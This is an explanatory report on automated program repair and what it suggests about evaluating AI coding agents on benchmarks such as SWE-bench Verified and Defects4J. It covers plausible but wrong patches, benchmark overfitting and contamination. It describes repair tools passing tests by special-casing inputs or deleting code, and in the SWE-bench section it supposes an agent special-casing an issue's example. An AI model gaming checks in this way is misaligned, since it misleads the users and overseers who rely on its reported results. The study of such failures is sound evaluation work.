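# Does performance on one coding benchmark predict performance on others? Program repair as a precedent for evaluating AI coding agents

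## Two kinds of overfitting and three kinds of prediction

Automated program repair software changes a buggy program until its tests pass, usually without human help. Research on it grew quickly in the 2010s, and researchers mostly measured their tools on a single collection of Java bugs, Defects4J. The tools did worse on other collections. Coding agents, which are newer, do a similar job. They are language models that run in a loop with tools to read, edit and execute code. Their developers have also relied heavily on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects on GitHub. Repair researchers have therefore already faced a version of the question of whether a good score on one coding benchmark predicts good scores on others.

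The answer depends partly on what one means by overfitting, since researchers in this field use the word for two separate faults, and partly on what one wants a score to predict. Both points are easier to understand with some background on how the systems work and how people grade them.

### How a repair tool arrives at a patch

Most repair tools take two inputs, a buggy program and its test suite. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with an expected output. *Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019), an overview of the field, describes failing tests as indicating the bug and passing tests as indicating behaviour the repair should not change.

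The tool first ranks places in the code by how suspicious they look, for example by finding lines that run much more often in failing tests than in passing ones. It then tries a change at a suspicious place. It might delete a statement, or copy one from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a programmer who got some logic wrong in one place probably got it right in another. The tool runs the tests on the changed program, keeps the patch if they all pass, and otherwise tries another candidate. GenProg, an early and influential tool, adds an imitation of evolution to this loop. It favours program variants that pass more tests, mutates and combines them, and continues until a variant passes all the tests or time runs out.

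Other tools work backwards from the tests. SemFix, for example, replaces a suspicious condition with an unknown, works out what value the unknown must take for each test to pass, and builds an expression that yields those values. In both designs, any change that passes the tests counts as a repair, so the programmer's intention matters only as far as the tests capture it.

Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number x, but its author has written it so that it simply returns x. The test suite contains two tests. Input 3 should give 3, which it does, and input -2 should give 2, which it does not. A repair tool could produce this:

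```
def absolute(x):
    if x == -2:
        return 2
    return x
```

Both tests now pass, but the function still returns -5 when given -5. The obvious fix, returning -x whenever x is negative, also passes both tests, so the tool has no basis for preferring it.

The absolute-value patch above is plausible but not correct. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) defines a plausible patch as one that produces the right output for every input in the test suite. A correct patch fixes the bug as intended. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on telling correct patches from incorrect ones, requires a correct patch to be semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, meaning that the two behave alike even if the code looks different. Nobody can check that on every input of a real program. Le Goues and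 colleagues note that researchers have used human judgment, comparison with the developer's historical patch, and extra tests that the tool never had. Human reviewers and larger test suites can still miss cases.

Special-casing a test input is an exaggerated example. Le Goues and colleagues give a similar one, using a function that classifies triangles, and call it deliberately extreme. They write that repair tools more often disable or delete functionality that the tests barely cover. In a survey of program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe a less blatant case, in which a function copies n characters from one string to another and overruns memory when n is too large. In all three tests, the correct number of characters to copy is 3. A patch that stops every copy at three characters passes all the tests, but it would also cut short any legitimate longer copy.

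### Defects4J

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) introduced a collection of 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, intended for research on software testing rather than repair. Each bug comes with a faulty and a fixed version of the program that differ only by the fix. Where a developer had mixed the fix with new features or general tidying, Just and colleagues separated it by hand. At least one test fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. In 2019, repair researchers were working with 395 bugs from six projects, and version 3.0.1 has 854 active bugs from 17 projects.

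*Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 tools, 22 of which had results on Defects4J. Researchers grade a Defects4J patch by running the tests to see whether it is plausible, then judging separately whether it is correct. The review counts bugs with plausible patches as "patched" and bugs with correct patches as "fixed", and for many of the evaluations it lists only the number of patched bugs.

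### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests, the proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without the developer's fix and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. They used each pull request's changes to test files for grading and the rest as the reference fix.

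An agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the grading tests. It explores the repository, edits files and submits a patch. The grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check whether the patch has broken something else. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks for which it gets credit. The checks for breakage are fairly extensive, with a median of 51 additional tests per task, but they come only from the test files that the original pull request touched, rather than the project's whole suite.

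OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, as a good one. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The line the developer added to the tests calls `kernS` on exactly that text and checks the result.

A test-based repair tool can use the tests its patch must pass to guide its search, whereas an agent on SWE-bench has to work from the issue. The agent cannot special-case a test input it has never seen, but it could special-case the example in the issue, and in the sympy task such a patch would pass the new check. Hiding the tests makes it harder for a wrong patch to pass, but the hidden tests still cover only a sample of what the program should do.

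Hidden tests can also reject correct solutions. One SWE-bench issue describes a setting that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores. To pass the grading test, a solution must produce a deprecation warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the issue. Because of problems like this, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and a serious objection from any of them excluded it. The screening removed 68.3% of those tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining ones.

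The subset is cleaner than the original but rather narrow. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the issues and that five of the twelve repositories supply over 80%. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, still publishes scores on it but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists plenty of successors to compare it with, which cover other programming languages, issues with images, and longer and harder tasks.

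### What else goes into an agent's score

A language model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. It needs a scaffold, the surrounding program that provides a loop, tools, prompts and limits. Epoch AI uses a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, receives the output and takes another action. The model has a command line and two editing tools, and there is a cap on how much text it may process. More elaborate scaffolds generate several patches and pick one. The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. A resolve rate therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and two published scores for the same model may not be comparable. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a separate "bash only" comparison meant to compare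 the models themselves.

Contamination is a different problem, in which the benchmark's tasks, or the code and fixes behind them, were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues and their solutions are on public web pages. When OpenAI released the Verified subset, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on them. A contaminated model might reproduce a fix from memory. It might also just be unusually good at working with Django's code, which is a real skill but doesn't help with a company's private code. The usual remedy is to use held-out tasks, which could not have influenced the system, for instance because they date from after its training ended. Looking up the answer during the test is a separate problem, and it has a more practical solution. Epoch AI prevents it by cutting off network access and deleting the part of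 each repository's history that contains the human fix.

### Overfitting the tests and overfitting the benchmark

In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it but does worse on new data. Program repair researchers have borrowed the term and use it in two senses.

Patch overfitting occurs when a patch passes the tests used to accept it but is not correct, as with the absolute-value function that fails on -5. Durieux and colleagues use the term benchmark overfitting for a tool that performs significantly better on one benchmark than on others. Their definition doesn't specify the cause of the gap. Any tool will score lower on a collection of harder bugs, so the gap counts against the tool only if the benchmarks are comparable. This report therefore uses benchmark overfitting to mean that a tool or agent does better on the benchmark it was developed or measured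 on than on comparable others. The hardest part is often establishing how much of a gap comes from difficulty.

Either kind of overfitting can occur without the other, though people often confuse them, perhaps because both make a tool look better than it is. If a tool finds plausible patches for 30% of the bugs in every collection, and two thirds of those patches are wrong each time, its patches overfit their tests badly, but its score on one collection predicts its score on the next very well. Another tool might produce only correct patches but fix 40% of the bugs in Defects4J and 10% in a comparable collection, because its author chose the edits it can make while studying Defects4J. That tool overfits the benchmark, even though none of its patches overfit their tests.

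The two kinds of overfitting also have different remedies. A third test, on -5, would expose the bad absolute-value patch, but it wouldn't show how well the tool works on other programs. Running the tool on a new collection of bugs would show that, but if the researchers count plausible patches, as Durieux and colleagues did when they compared collections, wrong patches can still inflate the scores on both the old collection and the new one.

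### Level, rank and gain

One benchmark can predict another in more than one sense. The invented scores below include agent A's results on both benchmarks before and after someone tunes it on the first.

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 40% |
| Agent B | 70% | 35% |
| Agent A after tuning | 85% | 40% |

The level is the score itself. It does not carry over here, because agent A resolves 80% of the tasks on the first benchmark and only half that share on the second. The rank is the order of the systems, and it does carry over, since A beats B on both benchmarks. The gain is the effect of an improvement. It does not carry over, because tuning adds five points to A's score on the first benchmark and nothing on the second.

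Which of these predictions matters depends on what it is used for. A company choosing between two agents needs only the order to be right, even if the level is misleading. If it wants to know how much of its bug backlog an agent could clear, it needs the level. A developer deciding whether a scaffold change is a real improvement, or a researcher claiming progress, needs the gain.

Researchers often use the Spearman correlation to summarise how similarly two benchmarks rank systems. It compares each system's position by score on one benchmark with its position on the other. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and a value near 0 means that a system's position on one benchmark is little help in predicting its position on the other. If five agents keep the same order except that the top two swap places, the result is 0.9. The calculation uses only positions, so halving every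 score on the second benchmark would not change the result. With only a handful of systems, a small change in order can shift the correlation substantially, and with just two it can only be 1 or -1, barring ties.

The Spearman correlation between two benchmarks can also be high when gains on one do not transfer to the other. In the table, agent A leads agent B on both benchmarks before and after the tuning, so the correlation is 1 each time. Detecting the lack of transfer requires measuring the same agent on both benchmarks before and after the tuning.

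## Repair patches that pass the tests and are wrong

In 2012, researchers reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in C programs, counting a bug as repaired if the patched program passed its tests. Most studies at the time used the same tests to build patches and to judge them, so a patch that worked only on the tested inputs counted as a success. In 2015, two groups checked what such patches did on other inputs.

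### Student programs with a second set of tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed the machine-learning practice of testing a model on data held back from training. They needed buggy programs with two independent test suites, and got them from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis. Students' saved submissions for six short C programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, included 998 different buggy versions. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignments' requirements. The researchers built the other mostly with KLEE, an automatic test generator, to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

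They then ran GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, on the 778 versions that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits instead of evolving a patch. Over repeated runs, GenProg found patches for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. A patch counted only if it passed every test the tool had used. On the held-back suite, the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the tests, and the average pass rate was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

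A patch that fails any test is wrong, so if the median patch passes 75% of the tests, at least half of the patches are wrong. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were also more likely to break its behaviour on the held-back tests than to improve it.

For example, one student's median function failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. The researchers gave GenProg the six KLEE tests and kept the instructor's seven for checking. One of GenProg's patches dropped a correct condition and added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The patch passed because only one of the KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test (2, 0, 1) the third number is the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8, where the student's original correctly returned 6.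 With the patch, the function failed two of the instructor's tests instead of one.

Smith and colleagues also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use. With only part of the suite, the tools produced patches that passed fewer held-back tests. The trend was statistically significant but explained little of the variation between patches. The origin of the tests made a bigger difference. Patches built from KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built from the instructor's tests did on KLEE's.

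The students also overfit, as their final versions often failed held-back tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed but not the tests themselves, so overfitting doesn't require a mechanical search or access to the tests. The comparison is with beginners, though, so it is weak evidence about professional developers. Ten years later, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, asked the same question about repair by language models.

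### GenProg's published patches

Programs of about 20 lines might be a poor guide to real software. Qi and colleagues re-examined the published patches from the evaluation that made GenProg well known, which used 105 bugs in large C programs. For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg had supposedly repaired, none of the patches produced the right outputs even on the existing tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, and ignored what it had printed.

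That left 18 bugs with plausible patches, and GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of them. TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) had been reported to fix 24 bugs and had correct patches for 2. A third tool, AE, had been reported to fix 54 and had correct patches for 3. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the error, so these verdicts don't rest on opinion alone.

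Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, either by deleting a line or block or by making the program return or exit early. This is an easy way to pass a test that fails because of a crash, provided no other test depends on the removed code. Some of the patches deleted security checks, exposing the program to buffer overflows, in which data is written outside the memory set aside for it.

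Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that does little besides delete code, to see how well deletion alone would work. It can delete a line or block, make a condition always true or always false, or insert a return statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, at least as many of each as any of the three earlier tools. The number of plausible patches is hard to accept as a measure of repair ability when a tool that cannot write new logic does so well on it.

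### From C to Defects4J

Defects4J had better tests than the C benchmark, whose old programs and careless test scripts might explain the wrong patches. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016) were the first to use Defects4J for a repair experiment, in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*. They ran three tools on 224 bugs from four of its projects. Two of the tools, jGenProg and jKali, were their Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, repairs faulty conditions by working backwards from the tests.

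The tools found 84 plausible patches for 47 of the bugs. One researcher compared each patch with the developer's fix, then defended the verdict to a colleague. If they disagreed or were in doubt, they recorded the patch as unknown. The review took more than ten full days. They judged 11 patches correct, 61 incorrect and 12 unknown. Even if all 12 unknown patches were correct, only 27% of the 84 patches would be correct. The 11 correct patches fixed 9 bugs, or 4% of those the tools had attempted.

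| Tool | Bugs with a plausible patch | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 35 | 5 |
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 |

Nopol is clearly ahead of jGenProg in plausible patches, with jKali not far behind. Nopol and jGenProg are level in correct patches, while jKali has almost none. The ranking by correct patches is shaky because there are few of them and some verdicts are missing, but it shows how a benchmark score based on passing tests can mislead about which tool is better as well as how good each tool is.

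Martinez and colleagues give two main reasons for the incorrect patches. Many removed or skipped code whose behaviour the tests barely checked. Others fitted the test data too closely. For example, if the failing test used a 2-by-2 matrix, a patch might work only for matrices of that size. But the tools could sometimes do real repair. In one case a method call lacked an argument, and jGenProg replaced it with a call from the same class that had the argument, exactly as the developer had done.

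### Constraint-based tools

Nopol's wrong patches suggested that other tools that derive a patch from constraints, instead of trying random edits, might have the same problem. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) studied these tools more closely in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*. They focused mainly on Angelix, a successor to SemFix that works backwards from the tests in much the same way but also tries to keep its new expressions close to the original code. Angelix's method is more systematic than GenProg's, but its constraints come from the same incomplete tests.

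Le and colleagues used part of the student-program collection from Smith and colleagues' study, and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed any held-back test. Of Angelix's 81 patches, 61 (75%) overfit. The rates for SemFix and two versions of Angelix with different methods of building expressions were between 80% and 90%. On a second collection, of bugs from programming contests, Angelix's rate was 54% and the others' ranged from 68% to 87%.

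Giving Angelix more of the instructor's tests made no consistent difference to its overfitting rate, which was 84% with a quarter of the suite, 94% with half and 78% with three quarters. This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Smith and colleagues. Le and colleagues suggest that constraint-based tools may be less sensitive to weak test suites. The two studies also used different measures. Smith and colleagues measured the share of held-back tests that a patch passed, while here a patch counts as overfitting if it fails even one. A patch can therefore pass more of the held-back tests and still count as overfitting.

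### Why the rates differ

Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) found better results when they tested seven repair tools on Java programs with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do for all permitted inputs. A verification tool can check a patch against such a specification without relying on a sample of tests. About 59% of the patches were correct, compared with 13% in the Defects4J experiment.

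A lenient check can't explain the higher figure, since a formal specification is stricter than a handful of held-back tests. In 2025, Zemín, Godio and colleagues compared the two in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. They took Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published and used the student collection's own test suite as a held-back check. Of the distinct patches, 422 passed. The researchers then wrote formal specifications for the programs and ran Pex, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program violates its specification. Pex found violations in all but 80 of the 422, so about 81% of the patches that had passed the held-back tests were wrong. Two thirds of the 422 came from a single assignment, finding the smallest of four numbers, and many were different patches for the same student's program. The exact percentage may therefore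 not carry over to other programs, but held-back tests clearly make patches look better than they are.

When Zemín and colleagues ran repair tools on the student programs themselves, correct patches were much rarer than in Nilizadeh and colleagues' study. GenProg found patches for 127 faulty programs and correct ones for 30, Angelix for 89 and 23, and Nopol for 32 and 6. Both studies checked patches against formal specifications, so the difference must come largely from the tools, the programs and the tests. Nilizadeh and colleagues used programs with exactly one bug each, whereas a student's program can contain several mistakes, all of which a patch must fix before the program meets its specification. The median function above, for example, had faulty equality checks in addition to the failure that GenProg was trying to repair. *Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Nilizadeh, 2021),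 a dissertation on wrong patches that pass the tests, describes a collection of 597 buggy programs with full specifications.

The choice of bugs also helps explain the gap between Angelix's two overfitting rates. Le and colleagues selected contest-program bugs in comparisons and logical conditions, because constraint-based tools are best suited to them. Defects4J contains many kinds of bugs in large programs. For 21 of the bugs that Martinez and colleagues examined, the tests were so weak that a patch could pass by deleting or skipping code.

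The 13% and 59% figures therefore measure different quantities, and no single rate of patch overfitting applies to repair tools in general. In every study, wrong patches made up a large share of the accepted ones. The studies covered two programming languages, several kinds of tool and four ways of judging patches: held-back tests, tests written to expose a particular patch, comparison with the developer's fix, and formal specifications.

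### Adding more tests

Adding tests blocked GenProg's incorrect patches but did not help it find correct ones. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, corrected the faulty scripts and ran the tool again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg can only delete code or reuse code already in the program, so the correct patch was often not among the changes it could make. A later system with a wider range of edits could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only 3 of those 20.

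Zemín and colleagues tried much larger test suites on the student programs. The table gives the number of programs with a correct patch, out of those with any patch.

| Tool | Original tests | With 100 to 300 extra tests | With 1,000 or more extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 23 of 89 | 33 of 36 | 16 of 20 |
| Nopol | 6 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GenProg | 30 of 127 | 10 of 256 | 11 of 193 |

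With the smaller addition, Angelix lost nearly all its wrong patches and found correct patches for ten more programs. With the larger addition, it ran out of time more often and lost many of its correct patches. Nopol lost most of its wrong patches and gained no correct ones. Oddly, GenProg found patches for twice as many programs under a stricter standard, while correct patches became rarer. The researchers attributed this to the randomness of its search.

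Angelix's success depended on having a correct version of each program. A test needs an input and the right output, and the researchers got the right outputs by running the correct version. Developers usually don't have a correct version, and if they did, they would have little need for a repair tool.

Without one, a test generator can still run the buggy program on new inputs and record whatever it returns as the expected output. This works for inputs that the buggy program already handles correctly. Take the absolute-value function that returns x, with its tests on 3 and -2. A bad patch might return -x whenever x is less than 3, which passes both tests but turns 1 into -1. The buggy function returned 1 for the input 1, so a generated test that expects that output would expose the patch.

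Now suppose the generator picks -5. The buggy function returns -5, so the generated test expects -5. The patch that special-cases -2 passes this test, and the correct fix fails it. For any input that triggers the bug, the generator records the buggy output as the expected output.

Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, studied generated tests as a remedy on 224 Defects4J bugs. Their method, UnsatGuided, supplies these tests to tools like Nopol that construct patches from constraints. The tests helped against patches that break working behaviour but rarely exposed incomplete fixes, because the generator had no way to determine the correct output.

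Smith and colleagues tested two other ways to reduce overfitting, and neither helped much. Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest change that still passed the tests did not change how much they overfit. Combining several patches for the same bug by voting on each output helped a little when the patches were poor to begin with, but made no significant difference otherwise.

### Is overfitting unavoidable?

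Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, argues that overfitting follows from the structure of the repair task, not only from weak test suites. Whether an arbitrary program meets its specification on all inputs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Repair tools also usually have only tests, not a full specification. On this view, researchers cannot eliminate overfitting and should work on measuring and explaining it instead.

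The argument rules out a checker that accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one for any program. We can't infer from it how often a given tool will be wrong, since the theorem applies equally to the tools whose patches were 59% correct and those whose patches were 13% correct. It is also still possible to prove a particular patch correct. In the slides for the talk, Al-Bataineh identifies restricted classes of repair problems that still allow formal guarantees, and proposes a measure of overfitting risk for other problems.

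Undecidability also seems unlikely to explain most actual overfitting. If the absolute-value function takes 32-bit integers, it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer could check them all. The special-cased patch still passes because the two tests give the right answer for only two of those inputs. The repair system needs more information about what the programmer wanted, and some of it can come from sources other than tests. Qi and colleagues describe Prophet, a system that learned from past human fixes what successful patches tend to look like and used this to rank its candidates. Prophet found correct patches for 14 of 105 bugs, compared with 2 for GenProg on the same bugs.

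## How repair tools fared outside Defects4J

In 2019 there was little evidence on whether Java repair tools that scored well on one collection of bugs also scored well on others, which is a separate question from whether their patches were correct. Of the 24 tools that Durieux and colleagues reviewed, 22 had results on Defects4J and nine on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs, but researchers had rarely or never used the other collections. Durieux and colleagues therefore ran the tools on five collections themselves.

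### Eleven tools and five collections

Only 11 of the 24 tools were usable. Of the other 13, four were not public, three no longer worked, three needed the user to point out the faulty class or method, and one failed to run for technical reasons. The remaining two worked only on Defects4J, though other researchers later adapted one of them, SimFix, to newer bugs.

Each usable tool had one attempt of up to two hours at each of the 2,141 bugs in the five collections. The 23,551 attempts took 314 days of computing time. The table below counts a bug as patched if at least one tool found a plausible patch for it. The last column gives the share of attempts that crashed, averaged over the tools.

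| Collection | Contents | Bugs | Average lines of code | Bugs patched | Attempts that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 6 open-source projects | 395 | 130,000 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 well-known algorithms | 40 | 190 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | 6 student assignments | 297 | 230 | 21% | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 8 Apache projects | 1,158 | 213,000 | 15% | 65% |
| Bears | 72 GitHub projects | 251 | 63,000 | 10% | 53% |

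IntroClassJava is a Java translation of the student programs that Smith and colleagues used to study patch overfitting.

Together, the tools patched nearly half of the bugs in Defects4J and between 10% and 30% of those in each of the other collections. Most individual tools had a similar gap. Nopol patched 27% of the Defects4J bugs and at most 11% of the bugs in any other collection. ARJA, which evolves patches much as GenProg does, patched 22% of the Defects4J bugs and at most 10% of those in any other collection.

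Durieux and colleagues checked each tool's gap with a chi-square test, comparing the number of bugs it patched with the number expected if the collection made no difference. Cardumen, which builds new expressions from templates found in the program's own code, patched 46 of the 2,141 bugs. At that overall rate it should have patched eight or nine of the 395 bugs in Defects4J, but it patched 17. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. For all 11 tools, the probability that the difference arose by chance was below 1%, and the researchers concluded that they all overfit Defects4J.

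The test doesn't support that conclusion for every tool, because it pools the other four collections, and two thirds of the pooled bugs are from Bugs.jar. Cardumen patched only 1% of Bugs.jar, but it patched 5% of Bears and 10% of QuixBugs, compared with 4% of Defects4J. jMutRepair, which swaps operators in conditions, patched 8% of IntroClassJava and 5% of Defects4J. For these two tools, the significant result mostly reflects their poor results on Bugs.jar.

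The test also treats the bugs as independent, although a single technical problem can affect a whole project. In Bears, for instance, the tools could not locate any of the bugs in the Spoon project because a file that its tests needed failed to load. The very small probabilities therefore make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

*On Benchmarks of Bugs for Studies in Automatic Program Repair* (Delfim, 2019), a thesis by one of the researchers behind the experiment, repeated the analysis without the small student programs and textbook algorithms, leaving only Defects4J, Bugs.jar and Bears. All 11 tools still did significantly better on Defects4J, so the excluded programs do not explain the result.

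### Three possible explanations

Durieux and colleagues suggested three reasons for the gap and left it to later studies to decide between them. They found it most plausible that developers had debugged and tuned their tools on Defects4J. For example, developers may have made sure that a tool's own libraries did not clash with those of the Defects4J programs, while similar clashes still broke the tool elsewhere. To show how much implementation matters, the researchers pointed to Kali-A and jKali, two Java versions of the code-deleting tool Kali. Kali-A patched 118 of the 2,141 bugs, while jKali patched only 52.

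Another possible reason is how Just and colleagues separated each fix from the developer's other changes. They left those other changes in the faulty version, which can therefore contain part of the fix. In one bug from Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the faulty version already has a new method, `isNegativeZero`, that contains part of the logic of the developer's fix. That would be very helpful to a tool that reuses existing code.

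The last explanation is that Defects4J simply contains more bugs of the kinds that the tools can patch.

How to interpret a Defects4J score depends on which explanation applies. If the tools have engineering problems, more programming work could improve their results elsewhere, and the repair methods themselves might be as good as they look. If the cause is the mix of bugs, the score may be accurate for bugs like those in Defects4J but a poor guide to others. If the faulty versions contain parts of the fixes, the score is too high even for bugs of the same kind, since a developer's real program would not contain parts of the fix.

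### How much of the gap is due to crashes

The crash rates are a partial check on the engineering explanation. On average, 65% of attempts crashed on Bugs.jar and 53% on Bears, compared with 21% on Defects4J. A crashed attempt counts as a failure to patch the bug, even though the tool may have crashed before trying a patch.

The table shows patch rates for nine tools, calculated for this report from the published figures. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of all bugs that the tool patched, and the second is the percentage excluding attempts that crashed.

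| Tool | Defects4J | Bugs.jar | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARJA | 22 → 22 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 6 |
| GenProg-A | 11 → 12 | 1 → 4 | <1 → 3 |
| Kali-A | 18 → 19 | 2 → 4 | 6 → 8 |
| RSRepair-A | 16 → 17 | 1 → 2 | <1 → 3 |
| jGenProg | 8 → 9 | 1 → 3 | 5 → 9 |
| jKali | 7 → 8 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 7 |
| jMutRepair | 5 → 6 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 10 |
| Nopol | 27 → 50 | 6 → 16 | <1 → 1 |
| DynaMoth | 19 → 20 | 11 → 20 | 0 → 0 |

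The table omits NPEFix, which is designed to crash on any bug other than a null pointer error. The table also omits Cardumen, because the tool's published shares of crashes and timeouts on Bugs.jar add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Excluding crashes barely changes ARJA's gap, with a rate of about 22% on Defects4J and 4% on Bugs.jar. The gaps also barely change for the three tools below it in the table, which share its code base. DynaMoth, which repairs conditions like Nopol but can also put method calls in them, has no gap once crashes are excluded, with a rate of about 20% on both collections. jGenProg, jKali and jMutRepair roughly match or exceed their Defects4J rates on Bears, but their rates on Bugs.jar are still much lower. Crashes therefore account for the whole gap for some combinations of tool and collection, and very little of it for others.

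Nopol and DynaMoth together patched only one of the 251 bugs in Bears, even though they crashed there less often than most tools did. Something other than crashes must be responsible, but the published figures don't show whether it is the bugs themselves or a technical fault that didn't cause a crash.

The recalculation still counts timeouts as failures, which is a weakness because timeout rates vary a lot between benchmarks. jGenProg ran out of time in 71% of its attempts on Defects4J and 28% on Bugs.jar. This makes little difference for ARJA, because excluding its timeouts as well would give rates of about 23% and 6%.

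The more serious weakness is that crashes are not random. Removing them means assuming that a tool would have patched the crashed bugs as often as the others. If crashes are more common in large, complicated programs, whose bugs may also be harder to repair, the corrected rates for Bugs.jar are too high. But some crashes were unrelated to the bugs or the tools. The researchers' software for running the experiment sometimes supplied the wrong settings, and 200 attempts on Bugs.jar failed because the command to start the tool was too long for the operating system.

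It is also unclear how much of the lower crash rate on Defects4J comes from tuning. Dividing a project into several modules can make a repair tool harder to set up, and Delfim found that Defects4J was the only one of the three real-project collections with no such projects. Its programs might therefore have been easier to run from the start.

The tools hardly ever crashed on the two collections of small programs. ARJA and Nopol had no crashes on IntroClassJava, but ARJA patched only 8% of its bugs and Nopol only 11%, so crashes can't be the general explanation for lower scores. Small programs are especially hard for tools that reuse existing code, though, because a program of 200 lines has little code to reuse.

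### How the bugs differ

Benchmark overfitting in the strict sense requires the collections to be comparable. Delfim compared the developers' fixes and found that those in Defects4J were smaller, with a median of 4 lines, against 8 in Bears and 11 in Bugs.jar. About 24% of the Defects4J fixes were of a single-line type, compared with 16% in Bears and 13% in Bugs.jar. But around half of the fixes in each collection involved a conditional block, and the three most common kinds of edit were the same.

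Some of the difference in fix size comes from how the collections were prepared. Just and colleagues removed unrelated changes from the Defects4J fixes, while fixes in the other collections may still include them. A repair tool does not need to reproduce unrelated changes, so a bug with a long fix in Bears is not necessarily hard to repair. Delfim considers whether Defects4J fixes are shorter because the bugs are simpler or because the fixes were cleaned, but does not determine how much each contributes.

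If the fixes really are simpler, we should expect higher scores. For *Benchmarking and Categorizing the Performance of Neural Program Repair Systems for Java*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) retrained nine neural repair tools, which learn to generate patches from past fixes, and tested them on bugs that developers had fixed in one place. The best tool fixed 44 of the 98 bugs that needed a change to a single element, such as an operator or a variable. No tool fixed more than about 3% of the bugs that needed changes to several expressions or statements. The tools were also better at correcting existing code (35% at best) than at adding missing code (10% at best). A collection with many short corrections will therefore produce higher scores than one with many long additions, even if nobody has tuned a tool to either.

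Aleti and Martinez (2020), in *E-APR*, looked for such differences in the data from the 11-tool experiment. They started with 146 features of the buggy programs, such as average method length. A search algorithm picked the nine that best separated the bugs a tool could patch from those it could not, and the researchers used these nine to place the bugs on a two-dimensional map. Most of the Defects4J bugs fell in a region where every tool except NPEFix found patches, while those from Bugs.jar, Bears and QuixBugs fell mostly where the tools failed.

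Aleti and Martinez took this as confirmation that researchers had been perfecting their tools for Defects4J. The map is good evidence that the bugs in Defects4J suit the tools, but it doesn't show whether researchers fitted the tools to those bugs or the match is a coincidence. Crashed attempts count as failures here too, so features typical of projects on which the tools crash could look like features of bugs that are hard to repair.

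### What happens when only correct patches count

All of these comparisons of the 11 tools count plausible patches, and on Defects4J most of the plausible patches from early tools were wrong. Durieux and colleagues left correctness out of their study and said that their conclusions did not depend on it. That is reasonable for conclusions about passing tests, but the tools' ability to fix bugs may not show the same gap.

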